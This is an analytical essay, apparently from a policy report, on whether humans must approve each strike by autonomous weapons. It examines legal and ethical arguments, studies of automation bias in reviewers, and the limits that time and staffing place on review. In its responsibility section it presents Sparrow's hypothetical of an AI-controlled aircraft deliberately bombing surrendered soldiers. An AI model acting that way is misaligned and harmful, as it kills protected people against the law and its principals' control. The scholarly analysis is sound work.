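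Asaro then argues that the law imposes a duty to deliberate as well as a duty to reach acceptable results. He holds that only people can have a duty to deliberate and that they cannot pass it to something that isn't a responsible agent, so nobody may delegate a decision to kill to a machine, however accurate it is. He compares this to a criminal trial. In his view, a computer that made better decisions than human judges would still violate the defendant's right to due process, because that right includes an appeal to human understanding.

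The obvious objection to requiring a human decision is that the laws of war exist to protect people, so they should set results and let armies choose the method. On this view, a machine complies better if it strikes fewer protected people than humans would. Heyns's 2013 report describes a version of this view, in which the right standard is how humans would have behaved in the machine's place.

This objection defeats one form of the legal argument. Human Rights Watch once claimed that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards at all, and *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) replied to its call for a ban. *Beyond the Ban* calls people who think machines will never be able to comply "techno-pessimists". Their view is a prediction about technology, and anyone who grants that the machine wrongly strikes 2 targets and the human 5 has abandoned that prediction.

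The duty to deliberate doesn't depend on that prediction, and the law gives it some support. Proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expected rather than the harm that followed, so an attack can be lawful and end terribly, or be unlawful and by luck hurt nobody. The law therefore regulates how attackers reach their decisions. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) makes the related point, about software that proposes targets, that the law leaves these assessments to people on the understanding that they have the training, information and time to make them.

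But Asaro requires this deliberation "in each and every case", which the law does not clearly do. He calls the requirement "implicit" and wants a treaty to state it. According to Heyns's 2013 report, some experts proposed that a commander could assess the expected civilian harm for a whole operation and then let the weapon identify the individual targets. Sari's point that the duty to verify applies to the actual object under attack is a reason to want more than this. Even so, the law supports human evaluation before an attack more strongly than human approval of every target.

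### Someone to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It hasn't malfunctioned. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks who should face trial here. His argument has five steps:

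1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can fairly answer for the deaths. Otherwise it treats its enemies like vermin, and nobody can punish war crimes.
2. The programmers are not fairly to blame if they warned of the risk, or if the machine learned to make choices that they could not predict.
3. The commander is not fairly to blame for a choice that the machine made and that the commander's orders did not determine.
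4. The machine cannot take the blame, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Nobody is left, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow compares machines that make lethal decisions to child soldiers. Children are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but not mature enough to take the blame for what they do.

Sparrow's argument covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, whose users take a known risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. The problem grows as machines choose in some fuller sense.

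Arkin replies that a machine without moral agency is a weapon like any other, and that a human must always bear responsibility for its use. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing agrees to answer for whatever the machine does. Heyns's 2013 report lists more practical measures. States could assign responsibility before a weapon is used, fit it with recorders and review the footage of every lethal strike.

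Sparrow's answer to Arkin is that an army can always name an officer to punish, but that doesn't make the punishment fair. If the officer could not control what the machine did, the army gets justice for the victims by treating the officer unjustly. Champagne and Tonkens partly avoid this problem, because their officer has consented to be held responsible. The law may be harder to satisfy, because traditional command responsibility applies when commanders knew, or should have known, that a subordinate planned a crime. It isn't obvious what a commander should have known about a complicated program.

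The assumed error rates help the defenders. A commander who knows that a weapon wrongly strikes 2 targets in 100, and who orders 100 strikes, should expect about two wrongful ones. The commander did not choose the victims but can fairly be held responsible for accepting the risk, as an artillery officer is. It would be harder to blame a commander whose weapon had a good record but learned something new in the field and began to attack ambulances. Sparrow's argument depends on whether the weapon is predictable, and an accurate weapon can still fail in ways nobody expected.

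Requiring human approval might not settle who is responsible for a mistake either. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on software to label objects on a screen as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if a label is wrong.

### A second check

The simplest argument, which doesn't depend on a theory of dignity or blame, is that a second look will sometimes catch a mistake the first one missed. Every decision-maker makes mistakes, and a wrongful death can't be undone, so the mistake has to be caught before the strike. A second look is therefore worth having whenever the deaths it prevents outweigh its drawbacks. Asaro comes close to this argument when he writes that any automated process, "even if measurably better than human performance", should face human review before it uses lethal force.

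The rule leads to three extra wrongful strikes only if the human replaces the machine. If the machine proposes 100 strikes and the human can only veto them, the human cannot add any wrongful ones, and stopping one of the machine's two mistakes halves the number of wrongful strikes. Someone who is worse than the machine at choosing targets can therefore still be useful as a check if they notice some of its mistakes.

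Reviewers also reject sound proposals. Suppose the reviewer rejects 10 of the 98 sound proposals. The army then carries out 89 strikes, of which one is wrongful, a rate of about 1.1%. If the reviewer rejects 49 of the 98, the army carries out 50 strikes and one is still wrongful. The rate is back at 2%, no better than if the reviewer had decided by coin toss. When a reviewer rejects a sound strike, the target may also go on to kill someone.

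This reasoning does not require the second check to be human. Another program, using different sensors, could do it. If a human would catch one of the two mistakes and the program would catch both, the program would be the better check. However, programs trained on similar data may share the same blind spots, while a person may notice something no designer thought of. That is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that depends on how well people catch machine errors in practice.

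### What each argument requires

| Argument | If the machine makes fewer mistakes | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dignity | Survives | Human judgement somewhere in the chain; on a strict reading, about each person killed |
| Law | The claim that machines cannot comply fails, but the duty to deliberate survives | Human evaluation before each attack, which may cover several targets |
| Responsibility | Survives for weapons whose behaviour is hard to predict | An answerable person who could foresee and control the risk |
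| Error | Survives if the reviewer catches some of the machine's mistakes | A reliable check, human or not |

Only the strict versions of the dignity and legal arguments support human approval of every target. Asaro combines them when he calls for "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force. Someone who holds this view has to either accept the three extra wrongful strikes, if people do decide worse than the machine, or keep the machine as an adviser and hope that people know when to follow its advice.

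Even Asaro would let negotiators consider exempting some borderline cases, such as reactive armour, which protects a vehicle by exploding outwards when something hits it, and defences against ballistic missiles. These systems mainly destroy projectiles, so he can exempt them and still insist on a human decision to kill. But a principle about killing doesn't cover irreversible decisions that aren't lethal. Heyns also limits his argument to force against human beings. The error argument does cover other irreversible harm, but a machine could do the checking. None of the four arguments therefore supports requiring a human decision in every lethal or otherwise irreversible case.

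Asaro, who holds the strict view, also requires the person deciding to have enough time, training and information, and to be accountable for the result. An officer who approves each strike within seconds would not meet that standard.

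## How well do human reviewers catch a machine's mistakes?

A human check prevents wrongful strikes only if the person notices when the machine is wrong. Psychologists have tested this since the early 1990s, at first with pilots and later with doctors, students and army cadets. The results vary widely, but people often let through mistakes they could have caught by looking at another instrument. People also reject correct advice, and a reviewer who does that too often can do an army more harm than the machine's mistakes would.

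### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of checking the evidence. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. An officer who approves a strike on a lorry because the software has labelled it a rocket launcher makes an error of commission. An error of omission could occur after an officer has approved a strike on a house and stopped watching the video because the software shows no warning. If a family then walks into the house, the officer doesn't see them and so doesn't call off the strike.

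The idea comes largely from research that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues did with NASA in the 1990s. They thought people used a machine's signals as a short cut, a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on trust, arguing that people rely on the machine because they think it is better than it is.

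Parasuraman and Manzey traced complacency to the same cause. Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, in which someone supervising an automated system notices fewer malfunctions than they would doing the job by hand. Automation bias is a fault in the decision. The two often occur together, as when the officer stops watching the video and then fails to abort the strike.

A mistake counts as automation bias only if the person could reasonably have used evidence that the machine was wrong. An officer who approves a mistaken strike after seeing only the label "rocket launcher" isn't showing automation bias, and neither is one whose commander allows no time to check the evidence.

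*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026, in *Philosophy & Technology*) distinguishes weak bias from strong bias. People show weak bias when they follow the machine without looking at the contrary evidence, which the paper regards as a kind of negligence. They show strong bias when they have seen that evidence and follow the machine anyway. This is deference, because they treat the machine as a higher authority than their own judgement.

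Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the right amount of trust in software depends on how well it performs, however confident the user is. They are responding to the point that a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis may be right to defer to software that she knows has a good record. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with irregular earnings is probably creditworthy, but the software labels the applicant high-risk. The officer defers because the software has usually been right, despite knowing that its training data contained too few people with such earnings.

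The loan officer does seem biased, but Jovchevski and colleagues also identify overtrust by whether decisions turned out right or wrong. That test is too harsh if applied case by case, because even someone who trusts a good system exactly as much as it deserves will sometimes accept one of its errors. This dispute doesn't affect the catch rate, since an officer who defers to the system misses the same mistakes whether the reasons for deferring are good or bad.

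An experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, suggests that strong bias is real. Participants judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate in a game, then chose whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who saw a message labelled as AI advice encouraging cooperation. Advice labelled as coming from an expert had no significant effect.

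### Following wrong advice

In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots faced an engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, although other cockpit instruments contradicted it. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of the pilots followed the automated checklist, whereas only 25% made the same error with a traditional one.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. They reported that people without the computer outperformed those who had a very reliable but imperfect one. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

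Eighty students each used a joystick to track a moving target while watching several gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events by pressing buttons. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

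Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of the students followed all six. They therefore caught about 35% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct answer was always on the screen.

Yet students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the other 12. The aid is therefore worth using if only total accuracy matters, but the drop on those 12 events is a good reason to worry if the human is meant to be a safeguard.

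Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) came closer to targeting with a simulated drone war in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but participants did not know that its opinions were random.

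The 135 people in the laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and the 423 people in an online version did so in 67.3%. The laboratory participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement their accuracy fell to 53.8%, slightly better than chance. Online, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's appearance hardly mattered. When a machine's answer appeared in a text box, people still reversed their identification in 65.1% of disagreements.

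These alarming figures measure participants' trust in the robot more than their ability to check its answers. Participants could not look at the marked image again and were not told whether their earlier answers had been right, so they had no good way to tell that the robot was guessing. Their confidence in their first answers averaged about 55 out of 100. Someone who half remembers a symbol and believes the robot is competent isn't foolish to defer to it, and by the stricter definition many of these reversals may not count as automation bias. Still, participants usually let the robot overrule them about whom to kill, with no evidence that it was competent.

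Experts with better evidence seem to defer to AI less readily. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI assistance, they dropped their own judgement for the AI's conflicting one. The change improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times.

### Experience and military training

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI are better judges of its advice. They studied 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst, which could be right or wrong, and could change their answer.

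Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI into one score. The estimated chance that people would switch their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the lowest scores, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the highest scores. They compare this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. Some knowledge of AI seems to make people more willing to follow its advice, until they know a lot and become more selective. But the differences are modest, and few respondents had scores near the top. Some people also switched to the right answer, so these figures don't directly measure how often people accepted the AI's mistakes.

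Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier trials with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing.

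The cadets probably caught fewer than 92% of the AI's errors. There were only two possible answers, so if a cadet's first answer and the AI's answer were both wrong, they would match, and the cadet would let the error through without switching. This probably happened fairly often, since cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly during practice, with no time limit.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from military training. The public's practice score was 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. However, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time chatbots had made AI far more familiar. The cadets were also volunteers from a single course, and none was yet an officer.

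Professional experience doesn't reliably protect reviewers from a machine's mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study in which wrong AI advice made radiologists of all experience levels less accurate at reading mammograms. In another study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Rejecting good advice

Some people have the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Seeing the machine make a mistake can cause it. Algorithm aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

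Kahn and colleagues report much more aversion than automation bias in their experiment. By their count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of the easier trials, and the public did so in 45.1%. These figures are too high to measure distrust. The AI was right in only about half of the trials, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of its correct advice. Most of them could do the task, so many must already have had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

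*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from 2025, contains clearer signs of distrust. Participants considered a military ethical problem with advice from a robot or a human. Several doubted that an algorithm could have moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Even participants who agreed with the robot gave their own reasons. But people who resist a computer's advice about whether to sacrifice some lives to save others may still accept its identification of a shape on a screen as a rocket launcher. In targeting, a mistaken identification can determine whether a strike seems justified before anyone considers the ethics.

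A reviewer who uses a machine sensibly may still gain little from it. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested a tool that flags possible undersea threats. Participants relied on it to a reasonable degree, but at times of day when they were alert, it did not help them detect or classify threats. Tired participants were more confident in their false alarms, so an exhausted officer's certainty is a poor guide to whether a veto is justified.

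Sometimes a person should not intervene. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots taking off from aircraft carriers. The US Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

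### From the laboratory to war

None of these experiments tested serving targeting officers with real software and real targets. Holbrook and colleagues state that their task does not resemble the way armed forces detect threats.

There are reasons to expect real officers to do better. They are trained, and in a planned operation they may have hours of video, other intelligence and several colleagues to consult. They also know that people will die. Stakes seem to matter somewhat even in a simulation. Holbrook and colleagues reminded participants that errors could kill children, and participants were less willing to change an identification from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian.

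But other differences make mistakes harder to catch in war. Roughly half of the AI's suggestions in the aircraft experiments were wrong, so an attentive participant had many chances to become suspicious. The cadets finished in a median of 12 minutes, too short a time for fatigue or boredom to matter much, while an officer may look at similar proposals every day for months.

Laboratory participants also have no superiors to answer to. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not think software for predicting reoffending was particularly reliable but preferred to use it anyway, because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. An officer could reason the same way, since he can blame the software if he approves its mistake but may have to explain himself if he overrules it and a real enemy escapes. Kahn and colleagues add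 that standard procedures might require officers to trust the software more than its accuracy warrants. Officers would then approve mistakes even if they had no automation bias.

The experiments therefore can't establish how often reviewers in a real targeting unit catch a machine's mistakes, but they make it unsafe to assume a high rate without measuring it.

### What it costs to catch everything

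Even an unbiased reviewer who examines every proposal carefully will miss some mistakes, because the evidence is ambiguous. A civilian lorry and a rocket launcher can look alike. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar, describes the resulting trade-off between approving mistaken proposals and rejecting correct ones.

Imagine that every proposed target arouses some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Wrong targets arouse more on average than sound ones, but the amounts vary, so they form two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the averages of these curves, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). A larger d′ means that the reviewer is better at telling wrong targets from sound ones. Let zero be the point halfway between the averages, and suppose the reviewer vetoes any target whose suspicion is above a threshold c. Then:

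Catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − c)

False-veto rate = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The threshold c appears in both formulas, so a reviewer who lowers it to catch more mistakes also vetoes more sound targets.

If software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong, and the reviewer has a d′ of 2, the results are as follows:

| Threshold c | Wrong targets caught, out of 100 | Sound targets vetoed, out of 900 | Strikes carried out | Wrongful strikes |
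|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 930 | 50 |
| 0 | 84 | 143 | 773 | 16 |
| −1 | 98 | 450 | 452 | 2 |
| −1.33 | 99 | 565 | 336 | 1 |

Catching 99 errors instead of 84 means vetoing 422 more sound strikes, or about 28 for each extra error caught. The curves never quite reach zero, so the reviewer would have to veto everything to be certain of catching all 100. Whether 565 false vetoes are too many depends on the targets. A commander might accept them if the targets are parked trucks that will still be there tomorrow. If the targets are launchers about to fire on a city, the vetoes could lead to more deaths than the errors would.

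A d′ of 2, which corresponds to getting 84% of cases right at a threshold of zero, is generous compared with the experimental results. Assuming that neither group favoured one answer, the cadets' 77% in practice would correspond to a d′ of about 1.5, and the 72% that Holbrook's laboratory participants achieved to about 1.2. With a d′ of 1.2, a reviewer would have to veto about 780 of the 900 sound targets to catch 99 of the errors.

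In this model, the reviewer can catch more errors without vetoing more sound targets only if d′ rises, for example through better evidence. For some mistakes, d′ is zero. If an outdated file lists a clinic as a command post, and the officer relies on the same file as the software, the clinic looks exactly like a sound target. The officer then vetoes such errors at the same rate as sound targets.

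Automation bias worsens both d′ and c. A reviewer with weak bias doesn't look at the evidence, which lowers d′. A reviewer with strong bias looks at it but demands more evidence before overruling the machine, which raises c.

### Why rare mistakes get through

The best threshold depends on how common mistakes are and how bad they are. If letting a wrong strike through is r times as bad as vetoing a sound one, the threshold that does least harm overall is:

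c = (1/d′) × ln[(sound targets ÷ wrong targets) ÷ r]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With 900 sound targets and 100 wrong ones, a threshold of zero is best for a reviewer who considers a wrongful strike nine times as bad as a false veto.

Now suppose engineers improve the software until only 10 of its 1,000 proposals are wrong. A target that looks suspicious is then much more likely to be sound, so it takes stronger evidence to justify a veto. If the reviewer's skill and values stay the same, the best threshold rises to about 1.2 and the catch rate falls from 84% to 42%, or about 4 of the 10 errors.

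A reviewer who kept the threshold at zero would catch about 8 of the 10 errors but would also veto 157 sound targets, or about 19 for every error caught. Someone who thinks a wrongful strike is 99 times as bad as a false veto should accept that tradeoff. Many commanders would not, and would probably tell the reviewer to reject fewer sound targets.

The formula assumes that the reviewer keeps looking, but people who rarely find a mistake tend to look less. Kahn and colleagues quote a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The more often Skitka's students estimated that the aid failed, the fewer of its wrong instructions they followed (correlation −0.44). This implies that students who thought the aid more reliable made more errors, although Skitka's text says the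 opposite. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task also followed more wrong instructions (correlation 0.66).

Reviewers can't catch mistakes in proposals they don't read, which limits their catch rate. If a reviewer approves half of the proposals unread, and mistakes are spread evenly across all the proposals, at least half of the mistakes will get through.

Better software can still reduce wrongful strikes. In the example, 16 got past the reviewer before the improvement and about 6 afterwards. The software made one-tenth as many errors, but wrongful strikes fell by less than two-thirds because the reviewer became more lenient.

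That leniency is dangerous if the software gets worse again, perhaps because the enemy changes its camouflage or the fighting moves to a city unlike those in the training data. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 proposals are again wrong, but after months of good proposals the reviewer still uses a threshold of 1.2. The reviewer will approve about 58 of those 100 wrongful strikes instead of 16.

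## How much time does a human need, and when is there too little?

A reviewer can run out of time for two reasons. A missile may arrive before anyone can make sense of what is on the screen, or commanders may have assigned so few reviewers that each has only seconds per target. Hiring more reviewers solves only the second problem, though both can look like an unavoidable result of the speed of modern war.

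### The time budget

A ship's radar first detects a missile skimming the waves at roughly 25 km, because the curve of the Earth hides it until then. A missile flying at 900 metres per second, more than two and a half times the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 28 seconds. If the ship first detects it at 2 km, the crew has about 2 seconds.

The operator doesn't get all of that time. The radar has to confirm that the object is real, the software has to display it, and an interceptor has to fly out to meet it. What remains is:

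Time for the human = (detection distance − interception distance) ÷ missile speed − processing time − interceptor's flight time

Suppose the ship must hit the missile at least 2 km away, the radar and software need 4 seconds, and the interceptor also averages 900 metres per second. The operator then has about 19 of the 28 seconds. A captain who wants time for a second shot if the first misses has to plan the first interception farther out. If it is planned for 8 km away, the operator has about 6 seconds.

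In that time the operator must notice the alert, understand it, decide and press a button. Research on automated cars gives some idea of how long the first and last steps take. *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) cites a simulator experiment in which drivers busy with something else took an average of 0.5 seconds to look up after a warning, and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds. An operator who reacted that fast to a missile 2 km away would have less than a second to think, even if the gun needed no time.

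Slower weapons leave far more time. A drone flying at 50 metres per second takes 200 seconds to cover 10 km. Earlier detection also helps. If an aircraft's radar detected the fast missile from above at 150 km, the crew would have nearly three minutes. The time available therefore depends partly on which sensors a navy has bought. But no sensor can give a tank crew time to deliberate about a rocket-propelled grenade fired from across the street.

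### How air defences divide the work

Navies solved the two-second problem decades ago by letting the machine fire. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships at close range, detects and shoots at fast incoming objects without human permission or input, according to Defense One (2025). Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to the UK Parliament, adds that the gun does this once the crew has activated its automatic mode, and that it can reportedly track six targets at once. The crew decides only whether to turn that mode on, so human oversight covers every activation but no individual engagement.

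The American Aegis and Patriot systems work at longer range, so their crews have more choice. Both can run at several levels of automation, which CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares:

- In manual identification, an operator decides whether each radar track is friendly, hostile or unknown. The evidence includes its position, speed and electronic emissions, and its response to "identification friend or foe", a radio query that friendly aircraft should answer.
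- In automatic identification, the software makes that judgement.
- In semi-automatic engagement, the software also picks out the threats, but an operator has to fire.
- In automatic engagement, the system fires at anything that meets preset criteria unless an operator halts it.

An Aegis crew can turn on some of these functions separately. It might let the software query every aircraft in one area, or remove false tracks caused by weather, while sailors still decide whether to fire.

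The US Army and Navy have used similar technology very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves very little time for a decision. The Navy preferred human decisions. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify an air track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Neither approach prevented disaster, as the Patriot shootings of 2003 and the Vincennes shootdown show, but the contrast means that the speed of the threat does not alone determine how much an operator does.

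Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts rockets, mortar rounds and missiles, also has to judge whether a target is worth intercepting. According to CEPA's *Iron Dome Shows AI’s Risks and Rewards*, the system's preset parameters determine whether an object is a rocket, whether it threatens something valuable and where to intercept it. The software can save interceptors by ignoring a rocket that it predicts will land in a field. If that prediction is wrong, people may die because the system did not fire. Public accounts of what the Iron Dome crew must approve are less clear than those for Aegis and Patriot.

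Automatic fire is easiest to justify at sea. As Defense One points out, a ship in open water that shoots at something approaching it fast is unlikely to hit bystanders, although it could. Armed forces are now introducing more autonomy in defences against drones on land, where there is more for debris and stray rounds to hit and more harmless aircraft may be nearby. The time available to decide may be the same on land, but a mistake is more likely to kill someone.

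Bode and Watts, in *Meaning-less human control*, cite an estimate that 89 states operate air-defence systems. Not all of these systems can fire automatically, but a rule requiring a human to approve every interception would affect weapons that many governments already rely on.

### Too many at once

One operator could probably deal with a single drone that takes 200 seconds to arrive. If 100 drones arrive within 60 seconds and five operators share them equally, each operator must deal with 20 drones and has 3 seconds for each.

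That figure assumes that operators start work only when the first drone is about to arrive. If radar detects each drone three minutes out, each operator has 240 seconds for the same 20 drones, or 12 seconds per drone, minus the time the interceptors need. Adding operators would also help, and 17 could give each drone 10 seconds even without the early warning. But each extra operator makes it harder to divide the sky among them, and a base may need that many people for only a few minutes a month.

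If five operators with no early warning have one minute to stop 100 drones, and each approval takes 10 seconds, they can approve 30 interceptions and the other 70 drones get through. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* argues that waiting for approval in a mass attack can kill more soldiers and civilians than letting a supervised system fire under rules set beforehand. It is defending Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor drone designed to destroy Russian drones without a human approving each interception.

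Destroying an uncrewed drone doesn't kill anyone directly, so a rule about lethal decisions might not apply to it. The danger is that an object targeted as a drone is something else. A commander could spend the whole 60 seconds deciding whether to open fire on the raid as a group, and that might be a better use of the time than 100 glances of 3 seconds or less. However, if a rescue helicopter has strayed into the area, approving the group as a whole won't protect it unless the software or an operator distinguishes it from the drones.

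### Too few reviewers

Most planned strikes have no such deadline. A warehouse will usually still be there tomorrow, so an attacker who hasn't finished checking it can wait. Waiting may waste an opportunity, but that is less serious than the risk to a ship's crew, who may die if they wait.

For planned strikes, the time available for review depends mostly on staffing. If software proposes 1,000 targets a day and each deserves a 10-minute review, the reviews take 10,000 minutes. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the army needs about seven reviewers on duty around the clock. That is 21 eight-hour shifts a day, or about 30 people if everyone gets two days off a week. The army would need about 60 people if two reviewed each target separately, or about 175 if one person spent an hour on each. These numbers are small for an organisation that can carry out 1,000 strikes a day.

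Seven reviewers are too few in practice, because proposals don't arrive evenly. They would be busy more than 99% of the time, so a queue that formed during a busy hour would hardly shrink afterwards. In a standard queueing model, where proposals arrive at random and review times vary widely around an average of 10 minutes, the average proposal waits almost three hours for one of seven reviewers. With eight reviewers, it waits about six minutes. A commander who sees three-hour waits might conclude that human review is too slow to work, even though one more reviewer would remove most of the delay.

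Adding staff lets a unit review more targets in a day, but it doesn't make each review faster. A 10-minute review leaves enough time to strike a warehouse, but not a mobile rocket launcher that will drive away in five minutes. For such a target, the army can shorten the review, keep watching the launcher while the review continues, or let it go. Letting it go is risky because it may then fire on someone. But the short deadline for the launcher doesn't justify rushing the review of the warehouse.

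In some battles, an army that decides faster than its enemy has an advantage, so slower review can hurt it. But with enough reviewers working in parallel, a unit can strike as many planned targets per day as before, each a little later. Reviewing strikes at the pace reported in Gaza and Iran would have required a large staff, but it would have been possible. An army that chose to employ too few reviewers would also have trouble arguing legally that a proper check wasn't feasible.

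### What time pressure does to judgement

People who have little time might rely on the machine more because they can't check it, but experimental results are mixed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, treats this effect as established. It cites a 2004 paper by the engineer Mary Cummings on decision aids for time-critical work, which advised against high levels of automation in risky settings because no such aid is perfectly reliable.

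Cummings helped run one of them, which Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues reported in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Sixteen people, mostly from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assigned missiles to missions. They could ask the software for a plan, which always obeyed the fixed rules but usually wasn't the best one. They had five minutes in the calm version. In the hurried version, new orders reversed the missions' priorities with 90 seconds left. Time pressure doubled the odds that they asked for a plan, but did not significantly change their performance. Asking for a plan is different from approving a mistaken one, though, and several participants said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been too stressed.

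Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) came closer to testing oversight in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*. People searched for targets in a simulated drone mission with help from an automated aid, and those under time pressure depended on it more. This improved results when the aid was highly reliable and made them worse when it wasn't.

A newer experiment suggests why people rely more on software when they are hurried. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed pairs of faces to 129 people for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw the answer from a simulated recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. They changed it in 17.7% of the two-second trials and 14.8% of the ten-second trials. Their first answers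 were worse when they had less time, so they disagreed with the software more often and had more reason to defer to it.

Deferring helped overall, raising accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but participants would have done better still by accepting all the software's answers. When the software was wrong, seeing its answer cut their accuracy by 44% in the two-second trials and 31% in the ten-second trials. The difference between the two speeds was not statistically significant, but the software made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of haste on people's ability to catch errors.

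The timing of automated advice may matter as well. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-rays of luggage. Time pressure made people without software less accurate. It also made people with software less accurate when the advice came before their own inspection, but not when it came after. People using the software still mostly did worse than the software alone.

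In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), the pathologists whose tumour estimates showed modest automation bias worked under a 10-second countdown for half of their samples. The AI's wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and in 19 of 280 without it. But the estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19 without it. The pathologists also moved their answers closer to the AI's when they had less time. With only 19 cases in each condition, the difference in the size of the errors is suggestive at best.

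Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings as contradictory. They cite *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008), by Rice and others, for the view that time pressure makes people rely more on automation, and Rieger and Manzey for the view that it can make them rely less. The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different things. People who follow a machine, like Skitka's students, can become more accurate overall and still be poor at catching its mistakes.

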